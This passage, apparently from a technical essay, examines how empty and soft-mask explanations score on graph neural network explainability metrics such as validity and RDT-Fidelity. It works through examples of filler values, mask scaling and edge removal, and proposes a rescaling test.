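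An empty explanation can earn points only if the evaluator keeps the graph's nodes and edges in place. If the evaluator deleted the unselected nodes, an empty explanation would leave no node to classify, and its validity would be undefined. SubgraphX, introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), also sets the features of removed nodes to zero instead of deleting the nodes, because deletion would significantly change the graph's structure.

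### The four-node example

The same effect appears in Funke and colleagues' toy model, which has no learned weights. The model outputs class 1 if four feature values add up to zero or more, and class 0 otherwise. If every value is zero, it outputs class 1, so the empty explanation is valid exactly when the original prediction was class 1. Its average validity is therefore the share of class 1 predictions.

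Small changes can flip the default class. If the rule were "more than zero" instead of "zero or more", the default class would be 0, although the model's answer would change only on exact ties. Filling with −1 instead of 0 would also make the default class 0. Funke and colleagues point out that setting just node 2 to −1 and the other nodes to 0 is enough to make the empty explanation invalid for class 1.

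Random filling gives less extreme scores. The features range from −2 to 3. Suppose each random draw is equally likely to be any of the six whole numbers in that range. The sum of four draws is zero or more with probability 986/1,296, or 0.76. The null RDT-Fidelity is therefore 0.76 for a class 1 prediction and 0.24 for a class 0 prediction.

Suppose the original prediction was class 1 and one of the nodes has the value 3. Selecting that node raises RDT-Fidelity from 0.76 to 0.95, because the other three draws would have to add up to −4 or less to change the class. Selecting it doesn't change Validity, which is 1 either way.

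For a class 0 prediction, selecting a node with the value −2 raises validity from 0 to 1 and RDT-Fidelity from 0.24 to 0.50. Validity thus arguably gives too much credit for a good selection in class 0, and it gives too little in the other class.

### Classes that need no evidence

In the toy model, the default class depends only on where zero happens to fall. Training can also produce a default class because having one makes the task easier. Longa and colleagues remark that graph networks tend to learn a "default" option for one of the classes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how this affects evaluation. If a model outputs class 0 unless it detects the pattern for class 1, no explainer can recover the pattern that the dataset's designers planted for class 0, because the model doesn't use it.

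*DT+GNN* (2022), which builds a graph network from decision trees so that people can read its rules, describes a model trained to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle. The model learned to recognize houses and treated cycles as "not houses". The paper argues that when bias terms decide the class, the model used nothing in the input, so an explainer should mark nothing as important.

On that view, the empty explanation is correct for such predictions and deserves its validity of 1. Null validity therefore includes both predictions that need no evidence and predictions that rest on real evidence but happen to fall in the default class, and the published averages don't separate them. In citation networks, the second kind is probably more common, since a paper in the default class presumably also contains words typical of its subject.

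A prediction that rests on an absence can still have a specific cause, and a test that looks only at the selected part can miss it. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as the smallest subgraph on which the model still returns the original label. They consider a classifier that labels a graph positive if it has no isolated nodes. A graph in which u₁ and u₂ are linked and u₃ is isolated gets a negative label, and a user would expect u₃ as the explanation. But any node taken alone is isolated, so u₁ reproduces the negative label just as well.

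A stricter notion is the prime implicant explanation, which must keep the label the same on every subgraph that contains it and include nothing unnecessary. Node u₁ fails because adding u₂ and the link between them gives a graph with no isolated node. Node u₃ passes because it stays isolated whatever else in the graph is added back. RDT-Fidelity is closer to this notion than validity is, since it also checks the explanation against many versions of the rest of the input.

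Training can favour trivial explanations too. Azzolin and colleagues study networks that choose a subgraph and then classify from that subgraph alone, with a penalty on its size. They prove that an idealised network of this kind, with perfect accuracy and hard selections, minimises its loss only if it always returns trivial explanations. This is because once the label is right, every additional edge increases the penalty without improving the prediction. For a default class, the subgraph can be as small as a single node.

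### Scores for the empty and full explanations

The table gives the two explanations' scores on each metric. The symbol p with no subscript is the explanation's RDT-Fidelity, and a is the share of elements that belong to the known answer.

| Metric | Better | Empty explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | high | p_d | 1 |
| RDT-Fidelity | high | Σ p_c·q_c | 1 |
| Fidelity−acc | low | 1 − p_d | 0 |
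| Fidelity−prob | low | average drop from real input to filler | 0 |
| Fidelity+acc | high | 0 | 1 − p_d |
| Fidelity+prob | high | 0 | average drop from real input to filler |
| Sparsity as mask entropy | low | undefined, set to 0 | log of the number of elements |
| Sparsity as share left out | high | 1 | 0 |
| Stability under random filling | high | 1/(1 + p(1 − p)) | 1 |
| Change in explanation after a small input change | low | 0 | 0, unless elements are added or removed |
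| Accuracy against a known answer | high | 1 − a | a |
| Precision against a known answer | high | undefined | a |

If the default class varies between nodes, p_d stands for the share of nodes that match their own default class.

The full explanation does not always achieve maximum scores on both plus metrics, although Funke and colleagues write that it does. For GIN on PubMed, the definition gives it a Fidelity+acc of only 0.50, because removing the whole input leaves half of the predictions unchanged. A smaller explanation could score higher if the input left after its removal led the model to predict another class.

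The probability versions give the empty explanation a better score if the model is unsure about the real input. Suppose a three-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.60 on the real input and 0.33 on filler. The empty explanation's Fidelity−prob is then 0.27, which looks fairly good for an explanation with no content.

Definitions also differ between papers. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a paper on evaluating explanations of graph networks, uses the probability of the true label instead of the predicted label, takes the absolute difference, and subtracts the average difference from 1. The empty explanation in the example scores 0.73 if the model's prediction is correct. It scores 0.97 if the prediction is wrong and the true label has a probability of 0.30 on the real input and 0.33 on filler. Selecting nothing can therefore score highest where the model is wrong.

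The stability formula has its lowest value, 0.80, at p = 0.5 and gives the same result for p and 1 − p. This favours the empty explanation, whose average RDT-Fidelity of 0.15 for the GCN on Cora gives a stability of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for GNNExplainer and 0.90 for Zorro with τ = 0.85. These figures are rough because the formula should be applied to each node before averaging, but they show that stability alone barely distinguishes Zorro from an empty explanation. Funke and colleagues' theorem that stability rises with RDT-Fidelity covers only values above 0.5, and every published RDT-Fidelity for the empty explanation on the citation networks is below that.

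The empty explanation is also perfectly stable by the definition that Yuan and colleagues use, because it never changes.

Funke and colleagues warn that when there are five house nodes and 100 others, accuracy can be high for a trivial selection of five neighbours, or even of none. The empty explanation classifies the 100 other nodes correctly and scores 100/105, or 0.95. Selecting five wrong nodes scores 0.90. An explainer that selects five nodes, two of them correct, makes six errors and scores 0.94, so it needs at least three correct nodes to beat the empty explanation. In the same way, GNNExplainer, with a precision of 0.40, could fall below the empty explanation's score of 0.84 on the synthetic graphs.

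A smaller known answer raises the empty explanation's accuracy further. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle within the house, like the whole house, led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. If the evaluator took the three-node triangle as the known answer, the empty explanation's accuracy in the example would rise to 0.97.

Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity into a faithfulness score that is zero for the empty explanation. Sufficiency is exp(−E), where E is the probability that perturbing the rest of the input changes the label. Necessity is 1 − exp(−E′), where E′ is the probability that perturbing the explanation itself changes the label. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two. The empty explanation has nothing to perturb, so its necessity and faithfulness are both zero. Its sufficiency alone would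 be misleading, since even an explanation that never preserves the label gets exp(−1), or about 0.37.

A correct explanation can also score zero for necessity. If the classifier checks whether a graph has any edges, a single edge is a sufficient explanation. But removing that edge from a graph with several edges doesn't change the prediction, so the explanation's necessity and faithfulness are both zero.

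*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which another combined score can rank a random explanation above an optimal one. The classifier outputs 1 only if the graph contains a particular cycle through all n nodes and has enough edges, a number that grows with n². The cycle is the right explanation, but it has only n edges. For large n, that is too few, so the classifier gives the cycle alone the default output of 0, as it does other small graphs, and the correct explanation fails the sufficiency test.

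### Scores with no defined value

The precision of an empty explanation is 0/0, because no elements are selected. Funke and colleagues report it as 0.00. One could also set it to 1, because an empty explanation contains no wrong selections, or leave the case out of the average.

The choice also affects real explainers, because thresholding a soft mask can leave nothing selected. Suppose an explainer returns nothing for 100 of 300 nodes and has a precision of 0.90 on the other 200. Its average precision is 0.60 if empty selections count as 0, 0.90 if the evaluator leaves them out, and 0.93 if they count as 1. That decision alone could move an explainer well up or down a ranking. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the answer that the explanation finds, avoids the problem if the evaluator computes it as twice the number of correct selections divided by the sum of the sizes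 of the selection and the answer. The empty explanation then scores 0.

The entropy of an all-zero mask is harder to define, because masks close to it can have very different entropies. As their weights shrink, a uniform mask over Cora's 1,433 features and a mask on a single feature both approach the all-zero mask, but their entropies stay at 7.27 and 0. Funke and colleagues set the entropy of the all-zero mask to 0, which is sensible for a measure of size but gives the empty explanation the same entropy as one that selects a single element. Without such a convention, one empty mask can make the average over all 300 nodes undefined.

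An explanation that selects every node but no features is also empty in effect. Its mask is all zeros, so the model receives only filler, as it does with the empty explanation. Its node entropy, however, is the largest possible. An evaluator who reports node and feature sizes separately therefore has to decide whether to count such an explanation as empty, and apply the same rule to every explainer.

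## The case that the tie comes from how soft masks are applied

The exact ties suggest that the model received almost the same input with GradInput as with the empty explanation. This can happen even if GradInput ranks the input's entries well. The order of the weights in a soft mask gives the ranking, but their size determines how much of each entry reaches the model. If all the weights are tiny, multiplying the input by the mask nearly erases the input.

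### A good ranking with small weights

For example, a model might have two classes and two non-zero inputs, x₁ and x₂. Class A scores 3x₁ + x₂, and class B always scores 0.5. On the input (1, 1), class A scores 4, so the model predicts A. The derivatives of A's score are 3 and 1, so a gradient method correctly ranks x₁ first.

Suppose the two inputs, x₁ and x₂, belong to different nodes and different features. The explainer gives x₁'s node and feature a weight of 0.3 each, and x₂'s node and feature a weight of 0.1 each. Multiplying node weight by feature weight gives x₁ a mask entry of 0.09 and x₂ an entry of 0.01.

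| Mask | Score of A | Score of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation (1, 1) | 4 | 0.5 | A |
| Soft mask (0.09, 0.01) | 0.28 | 0.5 | B |
| Empty explanation (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Soft mask divided by its largest weight (1, 0.11) | 3.11 | 0.5 | A |
| Top element only (1, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | A |

The soft mask and the empty explanation both fail, but the soft mask's ranking succeeds once its weights are large enough. The reversed ranking (0.01, 0.09) also fails, with a score of 0.12, so validity can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one at this scale.

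Rescaling doesn't guarantee that the test can separate the correct ranking from the reversed one. The reversed ranking also passes if we divide its weights by the largest one (for a score of 1.33) or keep only its top element (for a score of 1), because either input alone is enough to beat class B's score of 0.5. If class B scored 1.5 instead, only the correct ranking would pass.

### When a smaller input changes the class

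Shrinking the input does not change every model's prediction. Take a network that uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and has no biases. If every input is multiplied by a positive number c, the sums in the first layer are also multiplied by c. ReLU preserves this factor, since max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0), and so does each later layer. The class scores therefore satisfy

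f(cX) = c·f(X),

and their order stays the same. A mask with the weight 0.01 on every entry would have a validity of 1 for such a network.

Biases break this rule because they don't shrink with the input. As c approaches zero, the scores approach those for an all-zero input, and the model predicts its default class. In the example above, class B's constant score acts as a bias. A uniform mask preserves class A only if 4c is greater than 0.5, so c must be more than an eighth.

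Under random filling, small mask weights make the prediction depend almost entirely on the filler, even without biases. For example, a uniform mask with a weight of 0.01 gives the model 0.01X + 0.99Z, where Z is the random filler.

### What the released code shows

The evaluation script that Funke and colleagues released computes each mask entry as node weight times feature weight, without rescaling either weight. It then uses the mask to mix the input with the filler.

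The code also differs from the usual description of the two gradient methods. For Grad, it attaches a multiplier of 1 to every node and feature and differentiates with respect to these multipliers. This amounts to multiplying each derivative by its input value, adding up the products for each node or feature, and taking the absolute value of the sum. GradInput averages the absolute values of the same products. Both methods therefore give zero weight to a word that does not occur in the computational graph.

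The weights themselves are not in the release, but a rough estimate is possible. The code takes derivatives of −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. For a ReLU network without biases, the products of input and derivative add up to

−(log p + H),

where H is the entropy of the model's class probabilities. Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.70 and each of Cora's six other classes 0.05. Then log p is −0.36 and H is 1.15, so the products add up to −0.79.

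If the sums for the individual nodes all have the same sign, Grad's node weights add up to 0.79, and the same goes for the feature weights. Grad's published entropies for the GCN on Cora correspond to about 12 nodes and 59 features. If the weights are spread evenly, each node gets 0.066 and each feature 0.013. Multiplying the two gives about 0.0009, so the model would receive less than a thousandth of each selected entry.

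A more confident prediction shrinks the mask further, regardless of how well the explainer ranked the inputs. When the predicted class has a probability of 0.99, the total falls from 0.79 to 0.064 and each mask entry becomes about 150 times smaller.

GradInput's averaging shrinks its mask much further. Each feature weight is an average over the nodes in the computational graph (19 at the median), and each node weight is an average over all 1,433 features. Averaging instead of summing therefore divides every mask entry by about 27,000. With the same totals as before, a selected entry would have a weight of about 0.00000003. Products with opposite signs could make the totals larger, but even if both totals were ten times larger, the weight would be 0.000003.

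This would explain why GradInput ties exactly while Grad does slightly better. It also fits the differences between datasets. Each weight should be larger when fewer nodes share the total, and Grad's validity exceeds the null score by more on the datasets with smaller graphs. The average gap is 0.075 on CiteSeer (median graph size 7 nodes), 0.03 on Cora (19 nodes) and almost nothing on PubMed (32 nodes). This is weak evidence, because there are only three datasets and they also differ in other ways.

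The ties under random filling are exact partly because the evaluation script restarts its random number generator from the same seed for every explanation. GradInput and the empty explanation therefore receive identical fillings for a given node, so sampling noise doesn't separate their scores.

GNNExplainer's masks are on a very different scale. Its feature weights start near 0.5, and the default training run has 100 small steps, so the weights should stay roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. Most of them probably end near 0.27, because the penalty on each weight is much stronger than a typical feature's effect on the prediction. GNNExplainer returns edge weights instead of node weights, and in that case the script gives every node full weight. The model would then receive about a quarter of every feature, which is about 300 times the fraction it receives of Grad's selected entries.

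The code thus confirms that the evaluation applies raw weights. One can infer from the code and the published scores that these weights are small enough to cause the tie, but Funke and colleagues do not make this claim. The release also lacks code for some of the competing explainers, so it may not be the exact version behind every published figure.

### Is the explainer responsible for its scale?

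A gradient weight measures sensitivity, and its scale depends on arbitrary choices. Replacing GradInput's averages with sums would make its mask entries about 27,000 times larger on a median Cora graph without changing the ranking of any node or feature. One could argue that an explainer should return usable weights, and that GradInput deserves its score if it doesn't. This would be reasonable if a weight of 0.001 meant "keep a thousandth of this input", but gradient methods don't define their weights that way.

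The comparison also treats scale inconsistently. Validity depends on a mask's scale but entropy doesn't, so Grad's mask counts as a fairly large explanation when measured by entropy but is nearly empty when tested for validity.

### Converting soft masks to hard ones

Hard masks avoid the problem because every selected entry reaches the model at full strength. Funke and colleagues reran the comparison with their three conversion rules: the top 50%, the top 30%, and rescaling with a cutoff of 0.01.

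The rules apply to node masks and feature masks separately, so the shares multiply. Keeping 30% of the nodes and 30% of the features keeps 9% of the entries. For Grad with the GCN on Cora, the published entropies correspond to these typical sizes, with Zorro for comparison:

| Mask | Features | Nodes | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad, top 50% | 716 | 10 | 7,300 |
| Grad, top 30% | 430 | 6 | 2,700 |
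| Grad, rescaled and above 0.01 | 98 | 17 | 1,600 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 15 | 5 | 70 |

How much the rescaling rule keeps depends on how the mask's weights are distributed. Grad concentrates its feature weights, so the rule drops more than 90% of the features while keeping most of the nodes. GNNExplainer's feature weights are so similar that the rule keeps nearly all the features.

Cutting a soft mask down to its strongest edges can also change a prediction that the full mask preserved. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* examined this on a synthetic graph with 80 planted house-shaped subgraphs. The cut changed the predicted class for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 18% of PGExplainer's, and 39% of those from CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. For rooftop nodes, keeping only six edges changed the class for 66% of GNNExplainer's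 explanations.

Results in these tests depend heavily on the size of the cut. For the same rooftop nodes, the share of the planted structure that GNNExplainer recovered rose from 0.65 to 0.98 when the cut kept 20 edges instead of 6. Evaluators often set the cut to the known size of the planted structure, which gives the explainer information it wouldn't have in practice. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* instead recommends searching for a good threshold on a test set, and moving on to the next-best explanation whenever the class changes. The second recommendation may help users, but in a comparison it would raise validity by construction.

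### The scores after conversion

Each cell gives validity first and RDT-Fidelity second, all for the GCN.

| Dataset | Explainer | Soft mask | Top 50% | Top 30% | Rescaled, above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Grad | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.89 |
| Cora | GradInput | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Cora | GNNExplainer | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
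| CiteSeer | Grad | 0.28 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.84 |
| CiteSeer | GradInput | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| CiteSeer | GNNExplainer | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| PubMed | Grad | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| PubMed | GradInput | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| PubMed | GNNExplainer | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.95 |

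The tie disappears in every row for the gradient methods. On Cora, Grad's validity rises from 0.26 to 0.91 even when the conversion discards 70% of the nodes and 70% of the features. Grad's weakest result across the twelve settings is for GIN on CiteSeer at the 30% cut, with a validity of 0.53 and an RDT-Fidelity of 0.42, compared with null scores of 0.08 and 0.26.

Conversion also changes the ranking of the explainers. Grad has higher validity than GNNExplainer in all twelve settings when the top 50% is kept, and in nine when the top 30% is kept. The three exceptions are all on CiteSeer. GNNExplainer's large lead in the main comparison therefore depends on the soft masks, which undermines the claim that explainers built for graphs are superior.

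Funke and colleagues instead read the results as support for Zorro, which scores higher than almost all of the converted masks with far fewer elements. They are right about Zorro, but that doesn't support their claim about gradient methods.

### The case against relying on the converted masks

On Cora, the masks converted with the 30% cut keep about 430 features, while Zorro reaches a validity of 1.00 with about 15. A 430-feature mask might preserve many predictions whichever features it contained, but Funke and colleagues don't report results for a random mask of the same size. Their released code includes a similar random baseline, made of the explained node and four of its nearest neighbours chosen at random, but the published tables don't include its scores.

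The 30% cut may be more lenient for word features than it sounds. A Cora paper contains roughly 20 of the 1,433 words. At that rate, the 19 papers in a median graph would together contain at most about 380 different words. A cut that keeps 430 features would then keep every word that occurs, plus some that don't. Under zero filling, the feature mask would change nothing, and validity would test only the choice of about six nodes. RDT-Fidelity is a stricter test, because random filling can add words that the mask leaves out.

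The rescaled masks are better evidence for the gradient methods. They keep about 98 features and fewer entries overall than the 30% cut, yet Grad's validity on Cora is higher, at 0.97. But these masks also keep most of the nodes, so it isn't clear how much of the score comes from choosing the right words.

GNNExplainer may choose features almost at random, so it can serve as a rough substitute for the missing random baseline. If the penalty lowers nearly all its feature weights at the same rate, their final order mostly reflects their random starting values, which would also explain why GNNExplainer did so poorly in the retraining test. At the 30% cut, Grad's validity is higher than GNNExplainer's by 0.11 on Cora and 0.28 on PubMed, but lower by 0.01 on CiteSeer. The comparison is imperfect because GNNExplainer selects edges and Grad selects nodes. Still, GNNExplainer's validity of 0.80 on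 Cora suggests that much of Grad's 0.91 could come from size alone.

The conversion results show that applying the same masks differently removes the tie, so the tie is not a fixed property of Grad or GradInput. This is more a finding about the original test than about the quality of the gradient rankings, and it doesn't show how much better than chance those rankings are.

### The synthetic graphs

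On the synthetic graphs, GradInput scored almost the same as the empty explanation on RDT-Fidelity, even though most of the five nodes it chose were correct. Small node weights can't explain this near-tie, because the node masks in this test are hard.

The released code suggests that the tie comes from the feature weights. It converts the node mask to five selected nodes but leaves the feature mask soft and unscaled. If all ten features had the weight w, the model would receive wX + (1 − w)Z at the selected nodes. GradInput computes each feature weight as an average over all the nodes in the computational graph, roughly 30 judging by the empty explanation's accuracy of 0.84. So w is probably small, and the model receives mostly filler (Z) at the five correct nodes.

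Grad has an RDT-Fidelity of 0.70, compared with 0.56 for GradInput. The choice of nodes is unlikely to explain this gap, since GradInput's is slightly better. Grad's code adds up the contributions to each feature, while GradInput's averages them, so Grad should let more of each feature through. The two methods also combine positive and negative contributions differently, which could account for part of the gap.

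This evidence is valuable because both methods select exactly five nodes, so a difference in size can't explain it. But the doubts about whether the model relies on the house structure still apply.

### A test that could settle it

None of the three conversions isolates the effect of scale, because each of them also gives all the selected elements equal weight. A cleaner test would start from the same soft masks and change only their scale:

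1. Record the largest entry of each mask. If typical values for the gradient methods are well above 0.1, the explanation from small weights is probably wrong.
2. Divide each mask by its largest entry, keep it soft, and measure validity and RDT-Fidelity again with the same fillers. If scale caused the tie, the scores should rise well above the null score.
3. Shuffle the weights among the nodes and among the features, then rescale the mask and score it in the same way. If the shuffled masks do as well as the originals, the higher scores come from letting more input through, and the ranking adds nothing.
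4. Multiply Zorro's hard masks by 0.001. On Cora with the GCN, their validity is 1.00 at full strength. If it falls to about 0.22, small weights alone can make even a very good explanation tie with the empty one.

Step 4 is a control that doesn't depend on any assumption about gradient methods. Step 3 matters most for judging the explainers, because a rise in step 2 would show only that the original test was unfair to them.

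All of this would take little compute. Funke and colleagues released the trained models and the lists of explained nodes for the citation networks, and they report that the gradient methods take about 0.01 seconds per node on the synthetic graph. Their evaluation script also records the sum of each mask, so the original output files, if they still exist, would already show whether the weights were tiny.

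## The case that an emptied input is not missing information

Rescaling a mask changes how much of the selected input reaches the model, but the evaluator still has to replace the rest with something. A third possible reason for the tie is that this replacement is at fault. When every feature is zero, the model classifies a complete but very odd input, a set of papers without words, rather than an input with missing information. The null score would then reflect the model's biases and how it handles odd inputs, making it a poor reference point for any explainer.

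### The score an ideal filler would give

Even an ideal replacement value would leave a null score above zero. Suppose a model predicts three classes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the evaluator replaces each input with another real input drawn at random. The replacements are ordinary inputs that carry no information about the originals. The model still predicts each class at its usual rate, so the null score is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38. In general, the null score is Σ p_c², the probability that two random inputs get the same class, which is at least 1/K for K classes.

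Validity also can't show that a model is uncertain, because even a model that gives every class the same probability returns one of them. Fidelity−prob is better in this respect because it measures the drop in probability to 1/K.

The objection must therefore be that real fillers move the null score away from the ideal. The clearest sign is GIN on CiteSeer, where zeros give a null validity of 0.08, while randomly chosen real inputs could not average below 1/6, or 0.17. The objection is weaker on Cora, where the null RDT-Fidelity is close to the minimum.

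### Zeros, averages and blurs

For word features, zero means that a word is absent, which is itself information. Zero is also the most common value, so setting all of a Cora paper's features to zero changes only about 1.4% of them. The resulting all-zero paper is still unusual, even though each individual zero is ordinary.

Zorro's explanations suggest that zeros can disturb a model more than random values do. For GIN at τ = 0.98, the explanations preserve the prediction in 96% or 97% of random fillings, but filling with zeros changes the predicted class for 9% to 13% of the nodes. The gap is wider for the GAT on Amazon Computers. Part of the gap arises because Zorro chooses its elements under random filling.

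The **average** of a word feature is the share of papers that contain the word, about 0.014 for a typical word. Real papers have only 0 or 1 for each word, so averages also take the model outside its training data. Every node still receives the same features, so the standard GAT and APPNP again have a single default class. This class may differ from the one zeros give, because the first-layer weights now affect the scores. In the three-class example, switching from zeros to averages could move null validity from 0.50 to 0.20 only because the default class changed.

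A **blur** replaces each pixel of an image with an average of the pixels around it. Coarse shapes and colours survive, so a fully blurred image may still be recognisable, which should raise the null score. The equivalent in a citation network would be to replace a paper's features with the average of its neighbours' features. Papers tend to cite others on the same subject, so that average would probably reveal the class.

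### Random draws

Funke and colleagues chose random draws partly because a fixed zero or average favours a particular value. They also point out that some datasets don't allow zeros, and that zeros can interfere with a model's pooling step. Their example is min-pooling, which takes the smallest value among a node's neighbours. If those values are 2, 3 and 5, the result is 2. Replacing the 5 with zero changes the result to 0, although the 5 had no effect on it before.

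Sampling makes the null score vary less across settings but doesn't lower its average. Across the twelve settings, null validity with zero filling and null RDT-Fidelity both average 0.25, but the range narrows from 0.08–0.50 to 0.15–0.42 because the score no longer depends on the share of a single class. The average doesn't fall because every draw still leads to some class.

Inputs filled with random draws aren't ordinary either. Funke and colleagues draw each entry separately, so a paper filled this way has a realistic number of words, but the words come from every subject at once.

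The draws also replace only the features, and the edges can carry information too. On the synthetic graphs, which have eight classes, the null RDT-Fidelity is 0.55, far above 1/8. Each class combines a node's role in the house with its community. Random features hide the community, but a model can still infer the role from the edges. If it did so and guessed between the two communities, it would return its original class about half the time. This probably explains the high null score, and if so, the "empty" explanation on these graphs leaves much of the relevant input in place.

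### The filler can decide which explainer wins

The replacement value also affects some explainers' scores more than others'. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and scored them with two common tests, Deletion and Insertion. Deletion replaces pixels a few at a time, starting with those the explainer ranks highest, and adds up the model's score for the class after each step, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a higher total is better. The explainers' Deletion ranking changed considerably across 11 replacement values, including zero, the mean, noise, shuffled pixels and local averages.

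In a linear model, the best feature ranking for Deletion depends on the value r_i that replaces each feature x_i. Let the score be Σ x_i·w_i + b, where w_i is the weight of feature i. Replacing x_i with r_i lowers the score by (x_i − r_i)·w_i, so the best order ranks features by that quantity. With zero filling, it equals x_i·w_i, which gives GradInput's ranking. With averages or random draws, r_i is the feature's mean, and a different ranking may be best.

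Picard and colleagues prove the result for zero. They also claim that ranking by w_i alone, as Grad does, is optimal if the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, but their proof has the direction wrong. Positive noise on a feature with a large positive weight raises the score, so Grad's order is the worst one for Deletion. Grad's order would be optimal if the noise were negative on average.

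Their broader point still holds after the correction, as an example with weights (3, 1), input (1, 4) and b = 0 shows. Grad ranks feature 1 first, while GradInput ranks feature 2 first. Each cell is the sum of the scores after the first and second replacements, and lower is better.

| Replacement | Grad's order | GradInput's order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Feature averages of 0 and 3.5 | 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 | 6.5 + 3.5 = 10 |
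| Added noise averaging 0.5 | 8.5 + 9 = 17.5 | 7.5 + 9 = 16.5 |
| Added noise averaging −0.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 |

GradInput tied with the empty explanation under zero filling, the rule that suits GradInput best, at least in a linear model. This counts against blaming the filler for the tie.

### Removing information or staying close to the data

The Insertion ranking was more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a good sign. About 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the training data. The test effectively starts from the empty explanation, and explainers score well if they quickly bring the image closer to the training data.

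They therefore ask that a replacement value remove information and keep the image close to the data. They measure the first by how far the model's class scores fall, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. Among the standard replacement values, those that removed more information also moved the image farther from the data. With most of them, the model still confidently predicted a class when the whole image was replaced, so image classifiers have default classes too.

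A generative model that fills in plausible content doesn't avoid the trade-off. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the evaluator removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture. If the evaluator removes the dog, the generative model puts snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky".

Picard and colleagues instead propose a learned filler. They optimise an image to bring the values entering the model's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the image's mix of fine and coarse detail similar to that of real images. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fillers. But if the optimisation succeeds completely, the class scores equal the last layer's biases, so the filler changes the default class to the one with the largest bias rather than removing it.

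Concern about unfamiliar inputs predates this work. Picard and colleagues credit Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) with the argument that a model's output on such inputs depends on its random initialisation, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect. If so, retraining the network from a different initialisation could change its null score. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called the problem missingness bias and studied it in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and so provide a better-defined unit to remove. For graphs, *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) described the shift away from the training data as a confounder, a hidden factor that can link a selected subgraph to the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the subgraph's content.

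### Two ways to remove an edge

Explainers that select edges raise a further problem, because "removing" an edge can mean two things. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish deleting the edge, after which the model recalculates its weights for the remaining edges, from blocking the message along it, which leaves those weights unchanged. The two are equivalent in GIN but not in a GCN or in GATv2, a later version of the GAT.

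The difference between deleting edges and blocking messages can be large for an empty explanation. In a GCN, a node with three neighbours gives its own features a weight of 1/4. Both methods stop the node from receiving anything from its neighbours, but deleting all three edges raises that weight to 1, while blocking the messages leaves it at 1/4.

Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on edges to test how the kind of removal affects rankings. For 11 combinations of dataset and model where the two kinds differ, they built one ranking for each kind and scored each ranking under both. In ten combinations, the gap between the rankings depended on which kind the evaluator used. In nine, each ranking scored higher under the kind it was built for. A null score for edges is therefore comparable only with scores that use the same kind of removal.

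### Whether the distortion cancels out

Defenders of the null baseline can reply that it goes through the same test as every explainer. If zeros favour one class, they do so for both the empty explanation and GradInput, so the difference between their scores should still be informative. The conversion to hard masks supports this, since it raised the gradient methods' scores far above the null score without changing the filler. A strange filler alone therefore can't have caused the tie between the gradient methods and the null baseline.

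But the reply depends on the filler distorting both inputs equally, and a partly masked input can be less like the real data than a fully masked one. Suppose two linked nodes have values x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the real data. A model scores class A as x₁ + x₂, class B as 0.5, and class C as three times the difference between x₁ and x₂, so it never predicts C on real data. An explainer reasonably selects the first node, because its value determines the other.

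| Input | A | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First node only (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | C |
| Original (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| First node only (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |
| Empty explanation (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |

If the inputs are split evenly between the two kinds, the empty explanation has a validity of 0.50 and the explainer has a validity of 0. The all-zero input keeps the two nodes equal, while the explainer's selection makes them unequal, which never happens in the data.

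Soft masks can also introduce evidence into the input, a risk that Yuan and colleagues discuss. For this reason, *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a substitute model to handle fractional edge weights. An empty explanation has no fractional weights, so it can't serve as a control for their effect.

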